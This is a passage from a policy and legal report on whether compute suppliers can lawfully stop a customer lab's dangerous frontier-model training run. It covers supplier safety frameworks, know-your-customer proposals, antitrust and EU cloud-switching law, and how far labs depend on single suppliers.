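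Nvidia's framework has little to apply to, because the company has no frontier models under development, according to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, so the definition may exclude Nvidia's largest recent model, which the company's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-NVFP4* page (2026) calls "frontier-scale". The framework does suggest identity checks for heavy users of Nvidia's models, but not for buyers of its chips.

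Meta mostly buys computing. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is about how Meta manages its own development and releases.

| Company | Models covered | Closest reference to customers who train |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own, and other companies' models that it substantially retrains | None; it describes its infrastructure as the place where its own models are trained |
| Amazon | Its own | Protection of Amazon's models against malicious retraining by customers |
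| Google (Google DeepMind) | Its own "most advanced" models | None in its summary of the framework |
| Nvidia (Simkin and colleagues) | Its own | Limits on retraining frontier models with Nvidia's software |
| Meta | Its own | None in its statement of scope |
| xAI | Its own, "such as Grok" | A channel for reports from people who modify its models |

The only customers mentioned in these entries are changing a model that the supplier made. None is a lab training its own model from scratch.

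Some suppliers may have no safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. CoreWeave, Oracle and Nebius are not on the list, as expected, because the frameworks are for companies that develop frontier models and these three mainly rent out machines.

### The same model in three positions

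Suppose the founder's model could give meaningful help to someone with a general science education who wanted to make a known biological weapon. If Microsoft had trained the model itself, it would rate this risk as high and would have to reduce it before releasing the model, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Microsoft promises to pause development only if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". It might well decide it could mitigate this one, and finish the run.

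Other companies' promises about their own training vary. xAI and Meta promise to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. If a model crosses Amazon's thresholds, Amazon promises only not to deploy it without adequate safeguards, so it could complete a run like the founder's without breaking that promise. Extending these frameworks to customers would therefore not guarantee that a supplier stopped such a run.

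A second possibility is that the founder finishes the model and offers it through a supplier's platform, as Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon and Google. Amazon's framework would not apply, because Amazon did not develop the model. Microsoft's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, are broader and cover the "models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy", according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. A platform that sells other labs' models would presumably count, so Microsoft might have to consider the danger before listing the founder's model. But by then the training run would be over, and the founder could sell the model directly or keep it for his own use.

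In the case this report considers, the lab is still training on rented machines. The supplier has no safety framework to follow, only its contract and whatever acceptable-use policy comes with it, even though the chips and the danger could be exactly the same as in Microsoft's own run.

### What the joint commitments add

Microsoft traces its framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other companies, including Amazon, made around an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which the risks would be intolerable. They also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

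Renting out machines is not development or deployment in the ordinary sense. A supplier whose engineers worked closely with the lab might be said to help develop the model, but the commitments cover only each company's own models. If the founder's lab had signed them, he might be breaking his promise by continuing the training run, but his supplier would not be breaking its own by renting him the machines.

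The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar gap. Google, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. According to press reports, it deals with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which concern how a company governs itself. Google's auditor could ask how the company deals with dangerous training by its cloud customers, but the reports don't suggest that the auditor has to.

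### Proposals to give compute providers a duty

In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something like banks' "know your customer" identity checks in AI development. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed proposal for the US government. Microsoft's current framework contains no such check on customers who train on its cloud.

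Egan and Heim propose a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses, which providers can calculate from billing records. The government would review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Above it, providers would have to verify the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The government could also require them to refuse service to particular customers. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with help from industry, and other countries would ideally adopt similar rules so that customers could not avoid them by going abroad.

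Much of this was aimed at China. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on these rentals because they thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity.

The scheme would do little about the founder. His provider already knows who he is, and he would match a high-risk profile only if the government wrote one for labs with worrying test results. Even then, the provider would need to learn of the results. But the scheme would give the provider someone to report to, and the government could order the provider to cut him off. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows CoreWeave to suspend service in response to such a binding order.

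In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. It would not have covered an American founder. The reporting requirement relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

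California came closer to regulating the test case with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, who would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. But it also covered companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity and purpose, keep records, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

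The bill would have required the operator to be able to shut a customer down, but not to do so when a model turned out to be dangerous. Heim and colleagues found that providers can already cut customers off, so this requirement would have changed little in practice. It also would not have overridden a contract like OpenAI's. The bill probably would not have covered the founder's cluster anyway, because it applied only to clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and his 20,000 GPUs reach about a fifth of that at the speed assumed earlier.

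Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. The law that followed, SB 53, did not bring back SB 1047's shutdown requirement for cluster operators. An analysis for the California State Assembly says SB 53 is "much narrower than its predecessor" and relies on transparency from developers. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2026.

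### Whether suppliers should be answerable

The main argument that suppliers have a duty is that they can act. Heim and colleagues think compute providers should have both "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" for the AI systems they help to build and run. Egan and Heim add that a cloud provider can act more precisely than a chip maker, because it can limit a customer's computing as well as switch it off. The provider also has a stake in the customer's training run, because it earns rent from the computing.

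A company that can prevent harm usually isn't answerable for it unless the company also knows about the danger. *From Compute to Coercion*, a law paper on covert AI operations between states, proposes that governments set a provider's duties according to how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much control it has, what it can reasonably do, and how much leverage it has over the customer. The paper does not claim that providers already have a general duty of this kind under international law.

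In the test case, the provider has control and some leverage, but it doesn't know about the danger until somebody tells it. So a government might reasonably require it to respond to a credible warning. Requiring it to look for dangers in every large run would be harder to justify.

To examine the founder's model as closely as Microsoft can examine its own, a provider would need a copy of the checkpoint and people who understand biological weapons. Microsoft may retrain a model or connect it to other tools to find out the most it is capable of. Even companies with such staff find the work hard to standardise. Simkin and colleagues call it "infeasible" to prescribe specific controls for every type of model Nvidia deploys, because there are so many. A cloud provider would have fewer models to examine, since few customers train on this scale, but it would know less about each.

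The suppliers with the most expertise also have the worst conflicts of interest. Google tests its own Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, so it would be well placed to judge Anthropic's Claude. But it would have to examine an unreleased model from a competitor in which it owns shares. It could be too harsh because of the rivalry or too lenient because of the shares. CoreWeave has no competing model, but it has not published any way of assessing one. A law that made all suppliers answerable for their customers' training would rely on either rivals or companies with little experience of assessing models.

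It would also give private companies more power over which models get built. A lab could challenge a regulator's order under public law, but its only protection against a supplier would be its contract, and it may have signed much of that away. How often suppliers used this power would depend on what they were liable for. In the earlier example of a $10 billion liability, refusing a run broke even when it removed a risk of about 2.3 per cent. A supplier that stopped every run at that level of risk would stop about 42 harmless runs for every dangerous one.

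Most of these objections are weaker if the supplier doesn't have to judge the model. A law could require the supplier to suspend a run when a regulator or an approved outside evaluator found that the model had crossed a set threshold. The supplier then wouldn't need biologists and would have less opportunity to favour itself. But in the test case only the lab has tested the model, so the law would also have to make the founder share the results or let someone else run the tests.

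## Competition law and cloud-switching rules

A provider can break competition law by dropping a customer even if its contract allows it to. Competition law limits how a dominant company may treat its rivals and what competitors may agree among themselves. In the United States and the EU, a cloud provider that refuses a lab on its own runs little legal risk unless it dominates a market. Providers that agree with each other to refuse the same lab run a much greater risk, even if they all believe its model is dangerous.

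Europe also regulates how customers switch between clouds. Those rules mostly help customers leave, which makes a refusal easier to get round.

### One provider acting alone in the United States

US law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may decide whom to sell to, as long as it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits a monopolist from protecting its monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals.

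The best-known example of an illegal refusal is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor.

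The Supreme Court has been reluctant to extend *Aspen Skiing*. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer complained that Verizon gave rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. Verizon had never dealt with those rivals voluntarily, and it did not sell the same access to the public. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court added that a refusal to deal is unlawful only if it makes no economic sense except as a way of harming competition.

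A GPU cloud like CoreWeave could therefore refuse the founder with little risk of liability under Section 2. It builds no competing model, so it gains nothing from weakening his lab, and it is far from a monopoly. US courts usually require a market share well above half before they call a company a monopolist. Even AWS had only 28 per cent of the world cloud market in early 2026, ahead of Azure with 21 per cent and Google Cloud with 14 per cent, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The founder could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters of 20,000 connected GPUs, but he would still have to show that one provider dominated it.

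A provider that also builds models has more to explain if it cuts off a rival lab. SpaceX rents machines to both Anthropic and Google by choice, and would lose a great deal of rent by ending Anthropic's leases. If it left the machines idle, Anthropic could argue that SpaceX was sacrificing profit to hurt a rival, as the ski company did. If SpaceX used them to train Grok, it would have an ordinary business reason. Either way, Anthropic would have to show that SpaceX had a monopoly in AI models or a dangerous probability of getting one. That is hard to believe, because SpaceX rents out its chips only because Grok has too few users.

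Google is in a weaker position. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His later remedies also covered AI chatbots, which he saw as potential competitors to search. Google appealed. If Google Cloud cut off a lab with a popular chatbot, the lab could argue that Google was protecting its search business, but the lab would still have to meet the strict test in *Trinko*.

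### Several providers acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even between companies that are far from having a monopoly. Courts have treated some joint refusals to deal, or boycotts, as illegal without examining their effect on the market.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is a worrying precedent for a joint refusal to supply based on a safety test. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Its members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners. Radiant Burners, whose ceramic burner had twice failed to get the seal, claimed that utilities were refusing to supply gas to anyone who used it. The company also claimed that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer than some that had passed. The Supreme Court let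 the case go ahead and held that a joint refusal of this kind, if proved, was illegal in itself.

Courts have become more lenient since. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that boycotts are automatically illegal mainly when the companies involved have market power or control something their competitors need. Courts judge other boycotts under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

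The three hyperscalers might not qualify for the gentler treatment. Together they have 63 per cent of the cloud market, and their parent companies all develop their own models. If they agreed to refuse the founder, he could argue that three competitors had combined to deny him an essential input. CoreWeave and Nebius would look less suspicious because they have no models to protect, but they would still need to justify the agreement.

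A successful plaintiff in a US antitrust case recovers three times its loss. A supplier that lost such a case over the $252 million in extra rent from the earlier example would owe $756 million, more than half the value of the original contract.

Providers that reach the same decision separately do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone does not show an agreement. The social network Parler failed in 2021 to get its AWS service restored, partly because it had so little evidence of an agreement. If an outside evaluator published the founder's test result, every provider could read it and refuse him independently, but they could not safely ask each other first what they planned to do.

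A provider that stops the run alone may lose a customer to a competitor and halt the training for only a week. It would prefer to know that other providers will refuse the customer too, but asking them for that assurance creates a risk under competition law. A supplier they share could create a similar risk by coordinating the refusals. Nvidia's staff reportedly worried about antitrust law when the company sought to approve its cloud partners' tenants.

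### Refusal to supply in the EU

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. A company can be dominant with less market power than US law requires for a monopoly. EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40 per cent.

In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice ruled that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable. The publisher was unlikely to win because it could deliver the newspaper by post or sell it through shops and kiosks. An AI lab cut off by its cloud supplier would probably lose as well. Showing that another cluster would be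 more expensive or take months to find would not be enough.

The Court of Justice made some cases easier to win in February 2025. Italy's competition authority had fined Google €102 million for refusing to let an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. The court ruled that the refusal could be abusive even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had developed the platform for other companies to use as well as itself.

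Cloud services are also built for others to use, so a lab cut off by a dominant cloud provider with competing models could use the Android Auto ruling to argue that it need not prove the cloud indispensable. The provider would reply that the case was about making software work together, which costs little per extra user, not renting out scarce machines. No EU court has yet decided whether the ruling extends to cloud computing capacity.

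An existing customer could also cite *United Brands* (1978), in which the Court of Justice ruled that a dominant banana supplier could not cut off a long-standing customer who followed normal commercial practice and whose orders were not out of the ordinary. The customer had taken part in a rival brand's advertising campaign. The founder would argue that his lease is an ordinary order, and his provider would answer that training a model with a known dangerous capability isn't normal practice.

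Article 101 covers agreements between providers. The Commission would probably treat a joint refusal to serve one lab as a restriction of competition, and the providers would have to prove that the refusal's benefits outweighed the harm. The table applies both systems to the founder's lab.

| Who refuses the lab | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| One provider without its own models | Almost certainly lawful | Lawful unless the provider is dominant |
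| One provider with competing models | Lawful unless it has or nearly has a monopoly and gives up profit to exclude the lab | Risky if the provider is dominant, especially after the Android Auto ruling |
| Several providers by agreement | Possibly illegal in itself, with triple damages | Probably illegal unless the providers can prove that the benefits outweigh the harm |

### Whether safety is a justification

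A US provider acting alone can cite safety as its reason, and it needs no reason if it has no monopoly. Safety is a much weaker argument for an agreement between providers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition was unsafe.

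Providers could not defend a joint refusal just by arguing that a slower AI race would be safer. A common safety standard would be easier to defend. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit buyers if they rest on objective expert judgement and are set through a process that prevents companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing them. The process in that case failed because makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep out a competing plastic product.

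EU law has a precedent that is even less favourable to a dominant supplier. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to keep competitors' nails out of them, saying they were unsafe. An EU court ruled in 1991 that where public authorities enforce safety laws, it is not a dominant company's role to act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous. The court also noted that Hilti had never reported its concerns to the British authorities.

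In Europe, the supplier would be only partly right to say that no safety law covers the founder's run. The run would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If the founder offered the model in the EU, the Commission could investigate, and a court might ask why the supplier had not gone to the Commission first.

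The Android Auto ruling allows a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security. Like CoreWeave's right to suspend Meta's service, this exception would cover a model likely to attack the provider's network but not one whose biological capabilities were dangerous. EU courts have sometimes accepted agreements that restrict competition in order to serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional ethics. However, the Court of Justice held in its *European Superleague* ruling of December 2023 that this defence is not available for agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a boycott may well be one.

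Whichever law applies, a judge would look for signs that safety was a pretext. The provider's defence would be much stronger if it had published its test and threshold before the founder took the test than if it had invented them afterwards. It would also help if an outside evaluator had made the finding, and if the provider had asked only for a pause and offered to restore the service. The lab's lawyers could demand the provider's internal messages, and even one email about freeing up GPUs for a better-paying customer could ruin the defence.

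The provider would also have to explain how it treats its own models. If AWS stopped a customer's run over a capability that Amazon's safety framework allows during training, the customer would ask why Amazon held itself to a lower standard.

Providers that want a common standard can describe it to the US Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not stop the founder from suing, but it would probably make providers with cautious lawyers more willing to take part.

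### The EU's Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers in the EU move to a competitor or to their own machines. The table shows how its main switching rules would apply if the founder's lab were in the EU and he gave notice on day 45 of his run.

| Subject | Rule | In the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The customer need give no more than two months | Notice expires on about day 105 |
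| Transition | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible | The move ends by about day 135 |
| Retrieving data | At least 30 more days | The lab can copy its checkpoints until about day 165 |
| Switching charges | No more than the provider's own costs until 12 January 2027, then none | The lab saves about $500 on a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint, at 9 cents a gigabyte |
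| Leaving a fixed-term contract early | The provider may charge a proportionate penalty | The penalty could be far larger than any other cost of moving |

These rights belong to the customer, and the act gives providers no matching right to force a customer out. It does not list permitted reasons for termination, leaving those mostly to the contract and national law.

Cloud-switching rules could still hinder a provider that wants to stop a run. During a switch, the provider must take care to keep the customer's business going and continue the services in the contract. A founder who expected trouble could therefore announce on day 45 that he was leaving and claim service until day 135, well after the run had finished. The provider would answer that it owes only what the contract promises, and that a contract with a right to suspend dangerous runs does not promise uninterrupted service. This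 seems the better reading, but it depends on the contract including that right.

Article 13 of the act protects businesses against unfair terms imposed by the other side. A term counts as imposed if the customer tried to change it and could not. The article presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger party end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, which might well include a dangerous test result. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on how easily the customer could find a comparable service. The article also bars terms that give the party imposing them the exclusive right to interpret the contract. That could weaken acceptable-use policies in which the provider alone decides what counts as "harm".

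Article 13 covers only terms about data access, data use, and liability or remedies for data-related obligations. It probably covers a clause that cuts the founder off from his stored checkpoints, but it might not cover one about when the provider may switch off GPUs. It does not cover terms that both sides negotiated, such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

The switching rules also may not apply to a lease like the founder's. The act defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a shared and elastic pool of computing resources. If a provider reserves twenty thousand machines for one customer for three years, those machines are not shared or particularly elastic. In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for some older contracts for customised services, but the proposal excluded rented infrastructure.

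### The UK's voluntary measures

The UK has so far relied mainly on promises from the two largest providers, AWS and Microsoft. In July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Cloud services market investigation* recommended investigating whether the two companies should have "strategic market status". That status would let the CMA impose rules on each company, such as a duty to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The CMA made the recommendation because each company had up to 40 per cent of the UK market and customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026).

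In March 2026, the CMA decided not to open those investigations for the time being, after AWS and Microsoft announced changes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that by October the two companies had connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's, and dropped data-transfer fees for customers who leave. They had also begun offering AI tools that help customers switch, and a way for customers and rivals to request better links between services.

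The CMA wants more. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began collecting evidence on 19 November about how developers manage logins and access across clouds and how they use Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on large clusters. It plans another review in spring 2027 and CNA's *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* reports that it may still open a full investigation. (The CMA has separately proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a decision due by 13 February 2027, but this does not cover Azure.)

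None of these measures stops a provider from refusing to serve a lab, but they make a refusal slightly less effective because the lab can move its files more easily. Over a direct link of 100 gigabits a second, the founder could copy a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint in under eight minutes. He would still have to find 20,000 free GPUs and perhaps rewrite software tied to one company's chips, an obstacle the FTC staff also described.

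Strategic market status could matter more to a provider. If the CMA required AWS to offer fair and reasonable terms, a lab could complain about a vague right to stop any run that AWS considered harmful. A precise safety clause that applied to every large customer would be easier for AWS to defend.

### The EU's inquiries into AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The Commission opened inquiries into AWS and Azure in November 2025 and provisionally concluded in June 2026 that both should count as gatekeepers, although neither meets the act's size thresholds. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission cited high switching costs and the companies' AI tools and partnerships, which it called a "decisive factor"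 in the choice of cloud.

The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026) expected the final decisions in November, but on 30 November CNA reported they were still a few weeks away. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. AWS says competition in Europe is healthy, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

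A gatekeeper must let customers take their data elsewhere and may not make it unreasonably hard for them to end a contract. But the act's duty to give businesses access on fair terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. Under the current text, AWS could become a gatekeeper and still turn the founder away. Sources told CNA that the two companies will also face unspecified new conditions, which could change this.

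The act would also limit how a cloud provider could use monitoring data, because a gatekeeper may not use a business customer's non-public data to compete with that customer. If AWS estimated the size of a lab's training run for safety reasons, it would have to keep the estimate away from Amazon's own model developers. Labs might then have less reason to object to the monitoring.

According to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, the Commission is also examining whether the act suits cloud services at all. It aims to finish this third inquiry within 18 months of opening it, which would be about May 2027. If the Commission added a duty to supply cloud services on fair terms, a gatekeeper would need an exception to stop a dangerous training run.

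### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The proposal would set four levels of independence for cloud services that public bodies buy. The lowest requires data to stay on infrastructure in the EU, the third generally requires European ownership and control, and the highest allows no interference from a country outside the EU. The Commission estimates that only 1 per cent of public services need the highest level. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers For Software* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

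The proposal would hardly affect a private lab that rents from a private provider. The Commission could later require companies in certain sectors to assess the risks of depending on foreign clouds, but providers would still have the right to refuse to serve those companies. A lab worried that an American supplier would cut it off might choose a European one, but the European supplier could refuse it just as easily.

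Over several years, more European data centres would give labs more places to go after a refusal. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the procurement rules are more likely to preserve the present dependence on a few foreign providers than to help European ones grow. If so, the founder would still search mostly among the same American companies.

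## Labs with their own data centres, several suppliers or only one

A provider that lawfully cuts off a lab may only delay its training run, because the lab can resume from a checkpoint on other machines. The delay depends on how much compute the lab has elsewhere, whether any single cluster is large enough for the run, and whether the training software works on it. Meta could move a run from a rented cluster to its own data centres within days, while a young lab with one provider might wait months.

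### Where a run can resume

A supplier's share of a lab's compute is only a rough guide to its power over a training run. A provider with a tenth of the machines can interrupt a run that a provider with half of them can't, if the lab trains on the smaller provider's machines and uses the larger provider's only to serve customers.

The lab then needs another cluster of the right size in one place. SpaceX had trouble combining sites even with machines it owned. It tried to link Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, but slow connections and ageing network equipment hindered the work, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, so in a training run the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones. A founder who pieced together 20,000 GPUs from several small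 clusters would have similar trouble.

The founder's checkpoint takes minutes to copy over a fast link. His training text is 22 trillion tokens at about four bytes each, or 88 terabytes, which takes about two hours to copy at 100 gigabits a second. A lab that trains on video would have far more to copy.

Changing to another type of chip takes longer. Any chip can use the numbers in a checkpoint once the lab has converted the file, but the code is harder to move. Engineers have to replace the routines that do the arithmetic and pass results between chips, then check that small differences in rounding don't disrupt training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. This makes the company less dependent on any one supplier,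 but moving a half-finished run from one type of chip to another is harder than sending separate jobs to different chips.

### Labs that own their main clusters

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it helped design. SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Musk wants more than a million GPUs running there by the end of 2026. In late 2025, Meta planned to build $600 billion of data centres within three years, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*.

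No cloud provider can stop a run in a lab's own data centre. Google and Meta also rent machines, Google from SpaceX and Meta from CoreWeave among others, but these add to what they own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a newsletter's count of signed computing contracts, puts Meta's at $65.2 billion, about a ninth of what Meta plans to spend on building.

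Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold most of the votes at Meta and SpaceX, so both resemble the founder in the test case. Cloud providers therefore have the least power over two of the large labs whose boards would also struggle to overrule the founder.

### Labs with many suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but from many companies. In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over ten years. By 10 November, the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable because the later one covers more commitments, some of which run until 2045.

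The table shows the two labs' largest known contracts by supplier. OpenAI's figures come from AIStockWire's count. Anthropic's come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except Google's minimum. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that figure from a later version of the prospectus.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
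|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion (41%) | None listed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion (34%) | $45 billion (7%) |
| Amazon | $138 billion (19%) | $110 billion (17%) |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | None listed | $161 billion (24%) |
| Google | None listed | $121 billion (18%) |
| SpaceX | None listed | Up to $121 billion (18%) |
| Others | $42 billion (6%) | $106 billion (16%) |

OpenAI depends more on its largest suppliers, since Oracle and Microsoft account for three-quarters of its total. Its exit terms are mostly unknown because it has not published a prospectus.

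These shares cover many years of spending, and a lab may depend much more on one supplier today. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX earned about $5 billion that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of that spending went to a supplier that will soon be able to withdraw on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic planned to use those machines mainly to serve customers, so losing them would not directly stop a training run.

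Several clouds can also rely on the same chip maker. Google's chips, which Broadcom helps to design and produce, account for about 43 per cent of the Anthropic contracts in the table. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Broadcom's chips will make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's machines by the end of the decade. If Broadcom then stopped supplying them, Anthropic could not make up the loss by switching to another cloud that used the same chips.

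### Labs with one or two suppliers

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines both get computing power from Google. A lab that has built its software around Google's chips has few other suppliers to turn to. One is Fluidstack, a GPU cloud that was among the first outside companies to receive those chips, according to Liberal.gr. Google would still decide how many more chips Fluidstack received.

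A small lab loses a lot by spreading its compute across several providers. If the founder rented 5,000 GPUs from each of four providers instead of 20,000 from one, he could probably use only one of the four clusters for his run, so it would take 360 days instead of 90. His engineers would also have to maintain another set of software for each added provider, and he might lose a volume discount.

His smaller size helps him in one way. If his provider cuts him off, he has to find 20,000 GPUs, while Anthropic would need more than ten times as many to replace Colossus 1.

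### Leasing a building

A lab that wants its own data centre first finds a site with enough power and signs a long lease, usually before the developer has finished the building. It then orders chips and network equipment, installs them and runs its own software. This process is too slow to help a lab that has just lost its cluster. Anthropic, for example, has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from the developer TeraWulf for 20 years, with delivery during 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

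Anthropic calls its version of this strategy Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that its partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic owns little of this infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

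A landlord could lock the lab out or cut the power, but a commercial lease normally allows this only if the tenant has failed to pay or broken another term. A landlord has more freedom before the lease is final. Fermi, a Texas developer, ended a preliminary agreement to lease up to 650 megawatts to the GPU cloud TensorWave after the two missed the deadline for completing it. Fermi then found another customer for 600 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. A landlord with doubts about a lab could likewise let a deadline pass without accusing the lab of anything.

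### Joint ventures such as Stargate

In a joint venture, several companies share the cost of building data centres that none of them would finance alone. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were expected to split the cost of the $500 billion Stargate project, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The partners raise money, choose sites and build the data centres, and Oracle then supplies computing to OpenAI.

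OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft this way, but it now depends on Oracle. Oracle operates machines for OpenAI, so it can physically switch them off. Whether it is allowed to do so depends on a contract that neither company has published. The other partners could refuse to pay for the next site, but that would not affect a run at an existing one.

### Companies that own the chips

A lab can also lease chips that a separate company buys for it. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip maker Broadcom announced a platform to do this for Anthropic, as Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) describes. A new company borrows about $35 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. The deal should provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity.

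If Anthropic stopped paying, the company leasing it the chips could take them back. But CNA reports that neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases unless the other defaults, and a dangerous test result is not normally a default. Anthropic could pause training without defaulting, as long as it kept paying the rent. The lenders have little reason to care which model it trains, unless they think a disaster would bankrupt it.

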